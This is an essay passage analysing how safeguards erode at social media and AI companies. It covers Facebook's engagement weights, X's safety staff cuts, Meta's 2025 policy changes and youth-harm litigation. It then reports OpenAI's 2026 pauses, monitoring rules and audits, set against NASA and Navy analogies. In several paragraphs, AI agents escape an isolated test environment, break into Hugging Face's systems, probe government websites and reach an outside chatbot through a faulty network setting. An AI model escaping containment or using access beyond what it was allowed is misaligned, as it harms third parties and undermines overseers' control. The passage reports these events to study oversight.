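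The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in a post that every reaction had received the same bonus and that people used "love" far more often than "angry". A 2020 Facebook document listed 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. At five points per reaction, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. The objection is therefore fair for the feed as a whole but weaker for political posts, where angry reactions could be a large part of the response.

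Facebook's formula boosted posts predicted to draw shares or comments further down a chain of reshares. The company removed this boost for civic and health information in spring 2020, after tests suggested that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric.

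The 2018 change was abrupt, and Facebook announced its direction but not its weights. At the launch, the company could plausibly call it a recalibration, though it also served the business. Keeping the formula after staff had reported the side effects was closer to a deliberate trade-off, since Zuckerberg heard the proposal and set a condition that protected engagement. This differs from NASA, where the engineers who had assessed the O-rings believed they were safe enough to fly. Yet the condition resembles one feature of Vaughan's account, because staff who wanted a safer feed had to prove that their fix would barely reduce engagement. The fix for the angry emoji apparently did not reduce it at all, and Facebook could have found that out a year earlier.

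### The emergency measures of 2020

Before the US election of November 2020, Facebook prepared emergency measures, known internally as "Break the Glass", to slow the spread of inflammatory or false posts. It withdrew many of them after the vote, then hurriedly brought some back when rioters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One of these measures limited the weight Facebook used to promote live video to 60. According to Merrill and Oremus, that weight had been as high as 600.

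In December 2020, between the election and the riot, Facebook also dissolved its civic integrity team and moved the staff to other groups. Haugen, who had worked on the team, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in October 2021 that the company had in effect said that the election had passed without riots, so it no longer needed the team. If she is right, managers took the lack of riots as evidence that a safeguard was unnecessary, although the safeguard may have helped to produce that outcome.

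Facebook rejected this account. Guy Rosen, then its vice-president of integrity, said the company had merged the team into a larger one to extend the reach of its work. He also wrote that Facebook had adjusted the emergency measures in response to activity on the platform and advice from law enforcement, and had kept the ones it needed until February. This defence has some merit. The measures limited lawful posts as well as dangerous ones. Facebook had always intended most of them to be temporary, and withdrawing an emergency measure is different from lowering a permanent standard.

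Facebook removed the measures in stages and largely out of public view, but told staff directly about the team's dissolution. Of the four episodes, this one best fits normalization of deviance, but the case depends on what managers believed in December 2020, and Haugen's account of that is second-hand. She herself alleges deliberate conduct rather than innocent drift, saying that Facebook's leaders "repeatedly and knowingly" put image and profit ahead of the public good (Michigan Public, 2021). Her documents are also a biased sample, because she chose which ones to copy and many came from teams whose job was to find problems.

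### Twitter under Elon Musk

Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees the following week. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. In November he asked users to vote on a general amnesty for suspended accounts, and they approved it.

Outsiders learned how the takeover affected X's safety staff only because Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to demand the figures. In January 2024 the regulator published X's answers, which gave staffing levels just before the takeover and at the end of May 2023.

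| Staff working on trust and safety worldwide | Before the takeover | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees and contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X had also lost four-fifths of the engineers who might have written software to let a smaller safety team do the same work. Headcount is a poor measure of safety on its own, but the regulator also reported that X took 20% longer to respond to complaints about hateful tweets than before the takeover, and 75% longer for hateful direct messages. X later made a small move in the other direction, announcing plans in January 2024 to hire 100 moderators for a new safety centre in Texas.

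Musk took over Twitter with strong views about free speech while it was losing money, and he changed its safeguards in weeks, so normalization of deviance explains almost nothing about this case. He was open about the direction of the change, though not about its size. Where the changes saved money, they were a deliberate trade-off. Musk would call the looser enforcement a recalibration, since he believed that the old management had silenced lawful opinions. That belief may justify restoring particular accounts, but it doesn't explain why engineers who worked on preventing child abuse and fraud were dismissed along with other staff.

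### Meta's looser rules of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Since 2016, independent organisations had been rating posts for accuracy, and Meta had shown posts they rated false to fewer people. Meta said it would replace the programme with notes that users write and rate. It also dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Its automated systems would look mainly for illegal material and severe violations, and it would generally act on lesser violations only after a user reported them.

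Meta argued that its rules and software had removed too much lawful speech. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Some of its past rules also supported this argument. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped that May, as investigations into the origin of the virus continued. Facebook had been preventing its billions of users from discussing an open question.

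Meta's staff had been studying such mistakes for years. Cameron and colleagues list titles including "Perceptions of Over Enforcement", "Update on 'Over Enforcement'" and "Exposure to Integrity Harms is a Worse Experience Than 'Over Enforcement'". The last apparently argued that users minded harmful content more than wrongful removals.

Zuckerberg presented the new approach as a trade-off: Meta would miss more harmful posts but take down fewer innocent ones. In its first figures on the new approach, published in May 2025, the company reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the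 increases mainly to people sharing more such material, but said that its efforts to reduce mistakes had also contributed to the rise in graphic content.

Graphic content rose by roughly 30% to 50%, which represents a great many views on a service as large as Facebook, even though the figures look small. The fall in mistakes does not necessarily mean that Meta's judgement improved. If Meta removed half as many posts and was wrong about the same proportion of them, its mistakes would also halve.

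Prevalence has a different weakness, because it counts only what the current rules forbid. When Meta permits an insult that it used to ban, the insult drops out of the figures, so users can see more of it while the official prevalence of hate speech stays the same. NASA's engine records had the same problem when a cracked turbine blade stopped counting as a failure.

Meta made this change abruptly and in public, and its chief executive acknowledged the downside, so it was clearly a deliberate trade-off. It was also partly a recalibration, since an error rate of 10% to 20% is a good reason to require more certainty before removing a post. But the new rules also let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill because of who they are, which the error rate does not justify. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions independently, complained in April 2025 that the company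 had made the changes hastily and had not said what work it had done beforehand on their effects on human rights. The announcement came two weeks before the inauguration of Donald Trump, who had long accused the company of censoring conservatives.

### The trials over harm to young users

Individuals, school districts and governments have brought thousands of lawsuits alleging that social media companies knowingly designed their platforms to addict children. The companies deny it. In March 2026, in the first case to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark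 jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

In a much larger case, 29 states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland that August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety and had focused on how often and how long people used its products. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Zuckerberg was also due to testify. He never did, because Meta settled with nearly every state in the trial's second week. A federal judge quickly approved the agreement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

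Under a settlement, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta gives a total of $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate award to Texas. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to Facebook and Instagram. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta will stop showing them how many likes a post has, and an independent auditor will check its compliance.

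Under Meta's settlement, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours if YouTube and TikTok agree to similar terms. Several AI safety frameworks contain the reverse arrangement, in which a developer may relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones.

Some people who want safer products criticised some terms of the Meta settlement, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University regrets that teenagers must opt in to the non-personalised feed, since few people change their default settings. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects the age checks to make Meta collect more data about everyone, and fears that limits on sexual content could restrict material about LGBTQ+ identity.

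Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement kept much of the evidence from the public. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media would have preferred the trial to continue so that people could hear what Meta knew and when. A second test case in Los Angeles also ended in settlements. Meta settled with the two teenage plaintiffs around the start of jury selection, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). The March negligence verdict does not show what was known either, because a company can be negligent without realising how much harm it is doing. The verdict is therefore compatible with both normalization of deviance and a deliberate trade-off.

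A judge did find deliberate deception in a separate privacy case. In October 2026 he ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading users about their control over their data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The state's lawyers cited a 2010 article in which Zuckerberg assured users that they controlled how Facebook shared their information. The case also concerned a breach in which an outside firm obtained data from about 87 million profiles. On the judge's view, Facebook's practice never matched its public promise, so this was decoupling rather than erosion. Meta says it will appeal and calls the lawsuit a tax on speech.

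### What carries over to AI products

The lessons about metrics apply most directly to AI companies. Facebook's managers believed that comments were a sign of meaningful contact, and OpenAI's later treated a thumbs-up or a return visit as a sign of a good answer. Both measures were partly valid, but optimising for them also rewarded unwelcome results. Users' dissatisfaction appeared in Facebook's surveys within months, while its usage figures looked healthy. An AI company whose surveys and A/B tests disagree should investigate why before it launches.

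Facebook also used A/B tests to measure safety. Merrill and Oremus report that it once turned off protective measures for a subset of users, who then saw more misinformation and shocking content. An AI company could test a safeguard the same way, but some users would go without protection they might need.

Advertising is beginning to give AI companies the same incentive to increase use that social media companies have. Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from advertising, so any fix that reduced use would visibly reduce revenue. OpenAI began testing advertisements only in February 2026. Subscriptions also give a company a reason to keep people coming back, but subscribers pay the same fee however much they use the product, while advertisers pay more when people use it more.

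The free-speech argument applies less well to chatbots. Meta's complaint about mistaken removals rests on the fact that deleting a Facebook post silences a person. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, and when OpenAI trains a model not to give it, no user's post disappears. Over-refusal still matters, but the company is responsible for the chatbot's words in a way that Facebook was not responsible for a quarrel between two users. Chatbot conversations are also private. Researchers and journalists could see much of the anger on Facebook themselves, but outsiders usually learn of a harmful exchange with ChatGPT only if the user or a relative shares it.

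Mistakes may also be harder to correct in AI products. Facebook set the weight of the angry emoji to zero and could observe the result. A company that restores an old version of a chatbot loses the newer version's other improvements, and retraining can have side effects.

Social media also has no real counterpart to the AI safety frameworks that cover biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Facebook repeatedly adjusted its feed-ranking weights after they had caused harm by making the feed nastier. If an AI developer waited for the same kind of evidence before addressing a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, it would get that evidence only after an attack.

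## What has restored safeguards

Facebook took three years to remove the extra weight it gave to angry reactions, and Meta agreed to limit teenagers' screen time only after states sued it. AI companies have sometimes tightened their safeguards much faster. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, held back a new one because of safety test results, and changed its procedures for research and release. It is too early to know whether these changes will last, but NASA and the US Navy both reformed after disasters decades ago, with very different results.

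### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the break-in and to early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

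The break-in happened partly because a warning was not passed on. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May. When agents' activity crashed a shared system in early July, the leaders who handled it did not realise how significant such behaviour was. Their staff repaired the system, and testing resumed days before the break-in. This resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because different people in the company held different parts of the warning.

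OpenAI also had monitoring software whose current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company used such software on many training runs but not on these tests, so much of what it did next extended a safeguard to a new area rather than restoring one that had eroded.

The company promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When the monitoring software raises a serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run immediately (Fortune, 2026).

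These arrangements soon faced a real test on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's procedures. The 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI may not have classed this one as severe.

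OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. If OpenAI's date is right, its own monitoring probably prompted the pause, but if the decision came on the 25th, publicity may have contributed.

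In November the company introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher who wrote a program forgot to include a way to stop it.

### Tightening before harm and after it

Three days after the disclosure about government websites, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so OpenAI had a reason to look cautious. But holding back a model costs money, and the company says its earlier pauses had delayed its research considerably.

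| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What prompted it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training (August) | The break-in, and early evidence about Astra | Mostly after |
| Required stronger safeguards for Astra (September) | Evaluations showed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold | Before |
| Paused training and evaluation (September) | An agent reached the internet | After a near miss |
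| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Alignment tests | Before |

In both cases where OpenAI acted before any harm, it had a test for the danger and a standard to judge the result against. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, explains that the model had reached a threshold at which the company's existing framework required stronger safeguards. The two pauses came after OpenAI discovered that its models could get around controls it had trusted. Four decisions at one company don't prove a rule, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update fits the pattern, since no test could block its launch.

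On the day it held back the model, OpenAI also wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about how dangerous a system is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, the company required a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release.

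### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI added most of its protections for teenagers after harm had occurred. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec that December and clarified them in August 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists further protections on 30 October, the month eight states sued the company. The timing doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the changes, because OpenAI had been working on the problem for over a year.

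The rules also don't show how ChatGPT treats a teenager in distress. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT missed harmful patterns in long conversations, and Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists then advised teenagers not to rely on any leading chatbot for mental health support. Repeating that test on the October 2026 version would give better evidence of progress than comparing the rules. The repeat should include teenagers whom OpenAI's age checks mistake for adults, since rules for teenagers won't protect them.

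### NASA after Challenger

OpenAI's reforms are only a few months old, whereas NASA's reforms after the Challenger disaster can be judged over 17 years. NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint to include a third O-ring and heaters, and created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew.

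On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had usable pictures. The original design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but after many safe landings NASA had come to treat foam damage as a routine maintenance issue.

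Three months before Columbia's last launch, foam from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle's booster. Managers allowed flights to continue while staff looked for the cause, and the deadline for an explanation slipped until after Columbia was due to fly. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, as the Thiokol engineers had in 1986.

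The board concluded that several of the practices behind the Challenger accident had returned, including schedule pressure and safety staff who rarely spoke up. NASA had never made its safety staff fully independent of the programmes they were supposed to check, which still funded them. This supports Vaughan's warning in 1996, but it isn't a fully independent test of her theory, since she helped the board compare the two accidents.

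The redesigned joint caused no further accidents. Removing its third O-ring would have required a decision, but budget cuts and years of successful flights could weaken the safety staff without anyone deciding to weaken it. If the same is true of AI companies, OpenAI's Control Room may outlast its 30-minute rule, because the Control Room is part of the company's infrastructure, while the rule depends on tired people answering alerts at night.

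After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the investigation board recommended a separately funded technical authority with the sole power to waive technical requirements. NASA strengthened its independent engineering and safety staff, but its administrator kept the final say over launches. In 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the risk from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely. The shuttle program flew 22 missions after Columbia without another loss before it ended in 2011, but that was too few to show that the new arrangements would have lasted.

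### A reform that lasted

The US Navy has maintained a similar reform for more than 60 years. In April 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Within months, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme covering only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it surface after flooding. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

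Under SUBSAFE, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from a technical authority that is not responsible for the schedule. Staff must support each certification with measurements or records, and a history without accidents isn't enough. Every year they hear the story of the Thresher, so people born decades later know why the rules exist. The same practice could help companies with high turnover, where newcomers may never learn what a safeguard was for.

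Submarines might have become safer anyway as engineering improved, and the Navy doesn't have to release a new one before a competitor does. SUBSAFE also failed to catch a foundry metallurgist who falsified strength tests on submarine hull steel for about three decades. But the programme shows that standards don't have to decline after a long run without accidents. Its narrow scope probably helps. An AI company could apply the same discipline to a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, more easily than to every answer a chatbot gives.

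### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

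The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to review their framework at least every twelve months and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A changelog must explain how and why the framework changed.

There is no sign yet that these duties have made revisions easier to follow. Zhu compared revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect and found that, on the strict reading, companies failed to identify 60% of changes before and 67% after. The difference could easily be chance, since the comparison covers only three earlier revisions and five later ones.

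Zhu argues that the laws require the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision without saying which safeguards it loosened. Zhu would require companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Readers could then check the list against the old and new texts. This should make structural secrecy harder, because somebody at the company would have to go through the commitments one by one before publishing.

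A changelog works only if the old text remains available. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But it has withdrawn the first three versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. A company might also bury an important change among hundreds of trivial edits.

Making a promise legally binding can give a company a reason to promise less. OpenAI keeps its governance framework for legal obligations separate from the Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. This separation shows readers clearly what the law requires, but it may leave the more ambitious promises with weaker legal protection. In Zhu's figures, 78% of changes weakened commitments before SB 53 took effect and 72% did afterwards, which doesn't suggest a rush to weaken them. The figures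 don't measure how cautiously companies now word new promises.

### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. According to Reuters, the White House announced the deadline on 3 December, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could presumably withdraw.

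An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way a company hires its auditor strongly affects how honestly the auditor reports. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), researchers assigned auditors to randomly chosen factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The random selection makes this unusually strong evidence. Auditing AI would be harder, though, because nobody has a simple instrument for measuring whether a model is safe.

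In a related experiment, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says that four outside organisations, including METR, will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Inside access should help reduce structural secrecy, but OpenAI invited these assessors, and the Gujarat results are a reason for someone else to choose them.

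Auditors also need the old versions of a company's safety framework. Zhu points out that an auditor who checks the company only against the current version accepts every earlier weakening as part of the baseline.

### The risk of fixing the wrong rule

A rule that is hard to change can preserve a mistake. Regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, which let Boeing keep an older system for alerting pilots to faults. A completely new aircraft would have needed a modern one. A fixed baseline can therefore become too lenient as knowledge advances.

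Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, favours laws that make companies disclose their safety practices without prescribing them. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for more transparency in a 2024 TIME article, although they disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI. The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows which practices work best. A detailed law would turn today's guesses into requirements, and companies might keep spending money on an obsolete test because the law requires it.

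This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, especially since AI developers have already found some of the thresholds in their own safety frameworks too vague to apply. But a disclosure law lets a company weaken any safeguard as long as it explains itself. Anthropic announced and defended the end of its general promise to pause, and requiring it to list every change would not have prevented that. Disclosure protects people only if customers, employees or governments can object and the company has reason to listen.

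A law could instead regulate how companies change their rules. It could require a company to show its evidence before loosening a safeguard, wait a few weeks for objections, and check for harm afterwards. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't loosen a safeguard as soon as it became inconvenient. The waiting period should apply only to loosening, because a company that discovers a new danger needs to tighten its rules at once.

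### Changes inside companies

Barkett and colleagues warn that adding rules is unlikely to be enough, because people can follow every procedure and still drift towards disaster. They recommend changing who has authority, how staff raise objections and what counts as evidence of safety.

To stop small losses from adding up, a company could test each candidate version against several old versions as well as the current one. Simulations by Feng and colleagues support this approach, but no AI company has published results on how well it works in practice.

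Barkett and colleagues also want new evidence of safety for each more capable generation of systems, so that a successful release can set a precedent but doesn't count as proof. Safety cases could provide this evidence, but they can fail. A British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the document as paperwork and missed the danger. OpenAI's safety cases will help only if the people reviewing them are willing to conclude that a model isn't safe.

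Giving safety staff the authority to stop a release addresses production pressure, provided the managers in charge of the schedule cannot overrule them. SUBSAFE is the best evidence for this. OpenAI's leaders can still reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Safety staff may block too many releases if they can get into trouble only for approving them, which is a reason to leave the final decision with someone who can weigh benefits as well as risks. If leaders overrule safety staff, the board should at least learn of it before the launch.

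Written replies to dissent address structural secrecy and the tendency to demand proof from whoever is worried. Barkett and colleagues propose that a company record each safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, whoever approved the GPT-4o update would have had to explain why good A/B results outweighed the testers' doubts, and researchers would have had a record of what that person believed.

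There is little evidence that such replies prevent accidents. NASA's officials recorded their dissent in 2006, but Discovery would have landed safely whether or not they had. The American nuclear regulator formally gives staff a written decision on their objections, but such a process can exist for years without changing many decisions. Managers may also learn to write polished replies. A company could check for these problems by counting how often objections delay or change a release.

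No-fault incident reports counter false confidence by revealing accidents that nearly happened. The aviation industry learned their value from a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew misunderstood when they could descend, and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

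The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing them, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty. When Denmark gave air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The increase shows that many incidents had gone unreported, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

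According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This is a useful start, but an employee who caused an incident may still worry about being blamed, and the group is part of the company. An independent body that collected near misses from every developer could warn all of them at once. It would still miss some of the gradual changes that matter most, because an engineer whose update removes a medical disclaimer may not realize there is anything to report.
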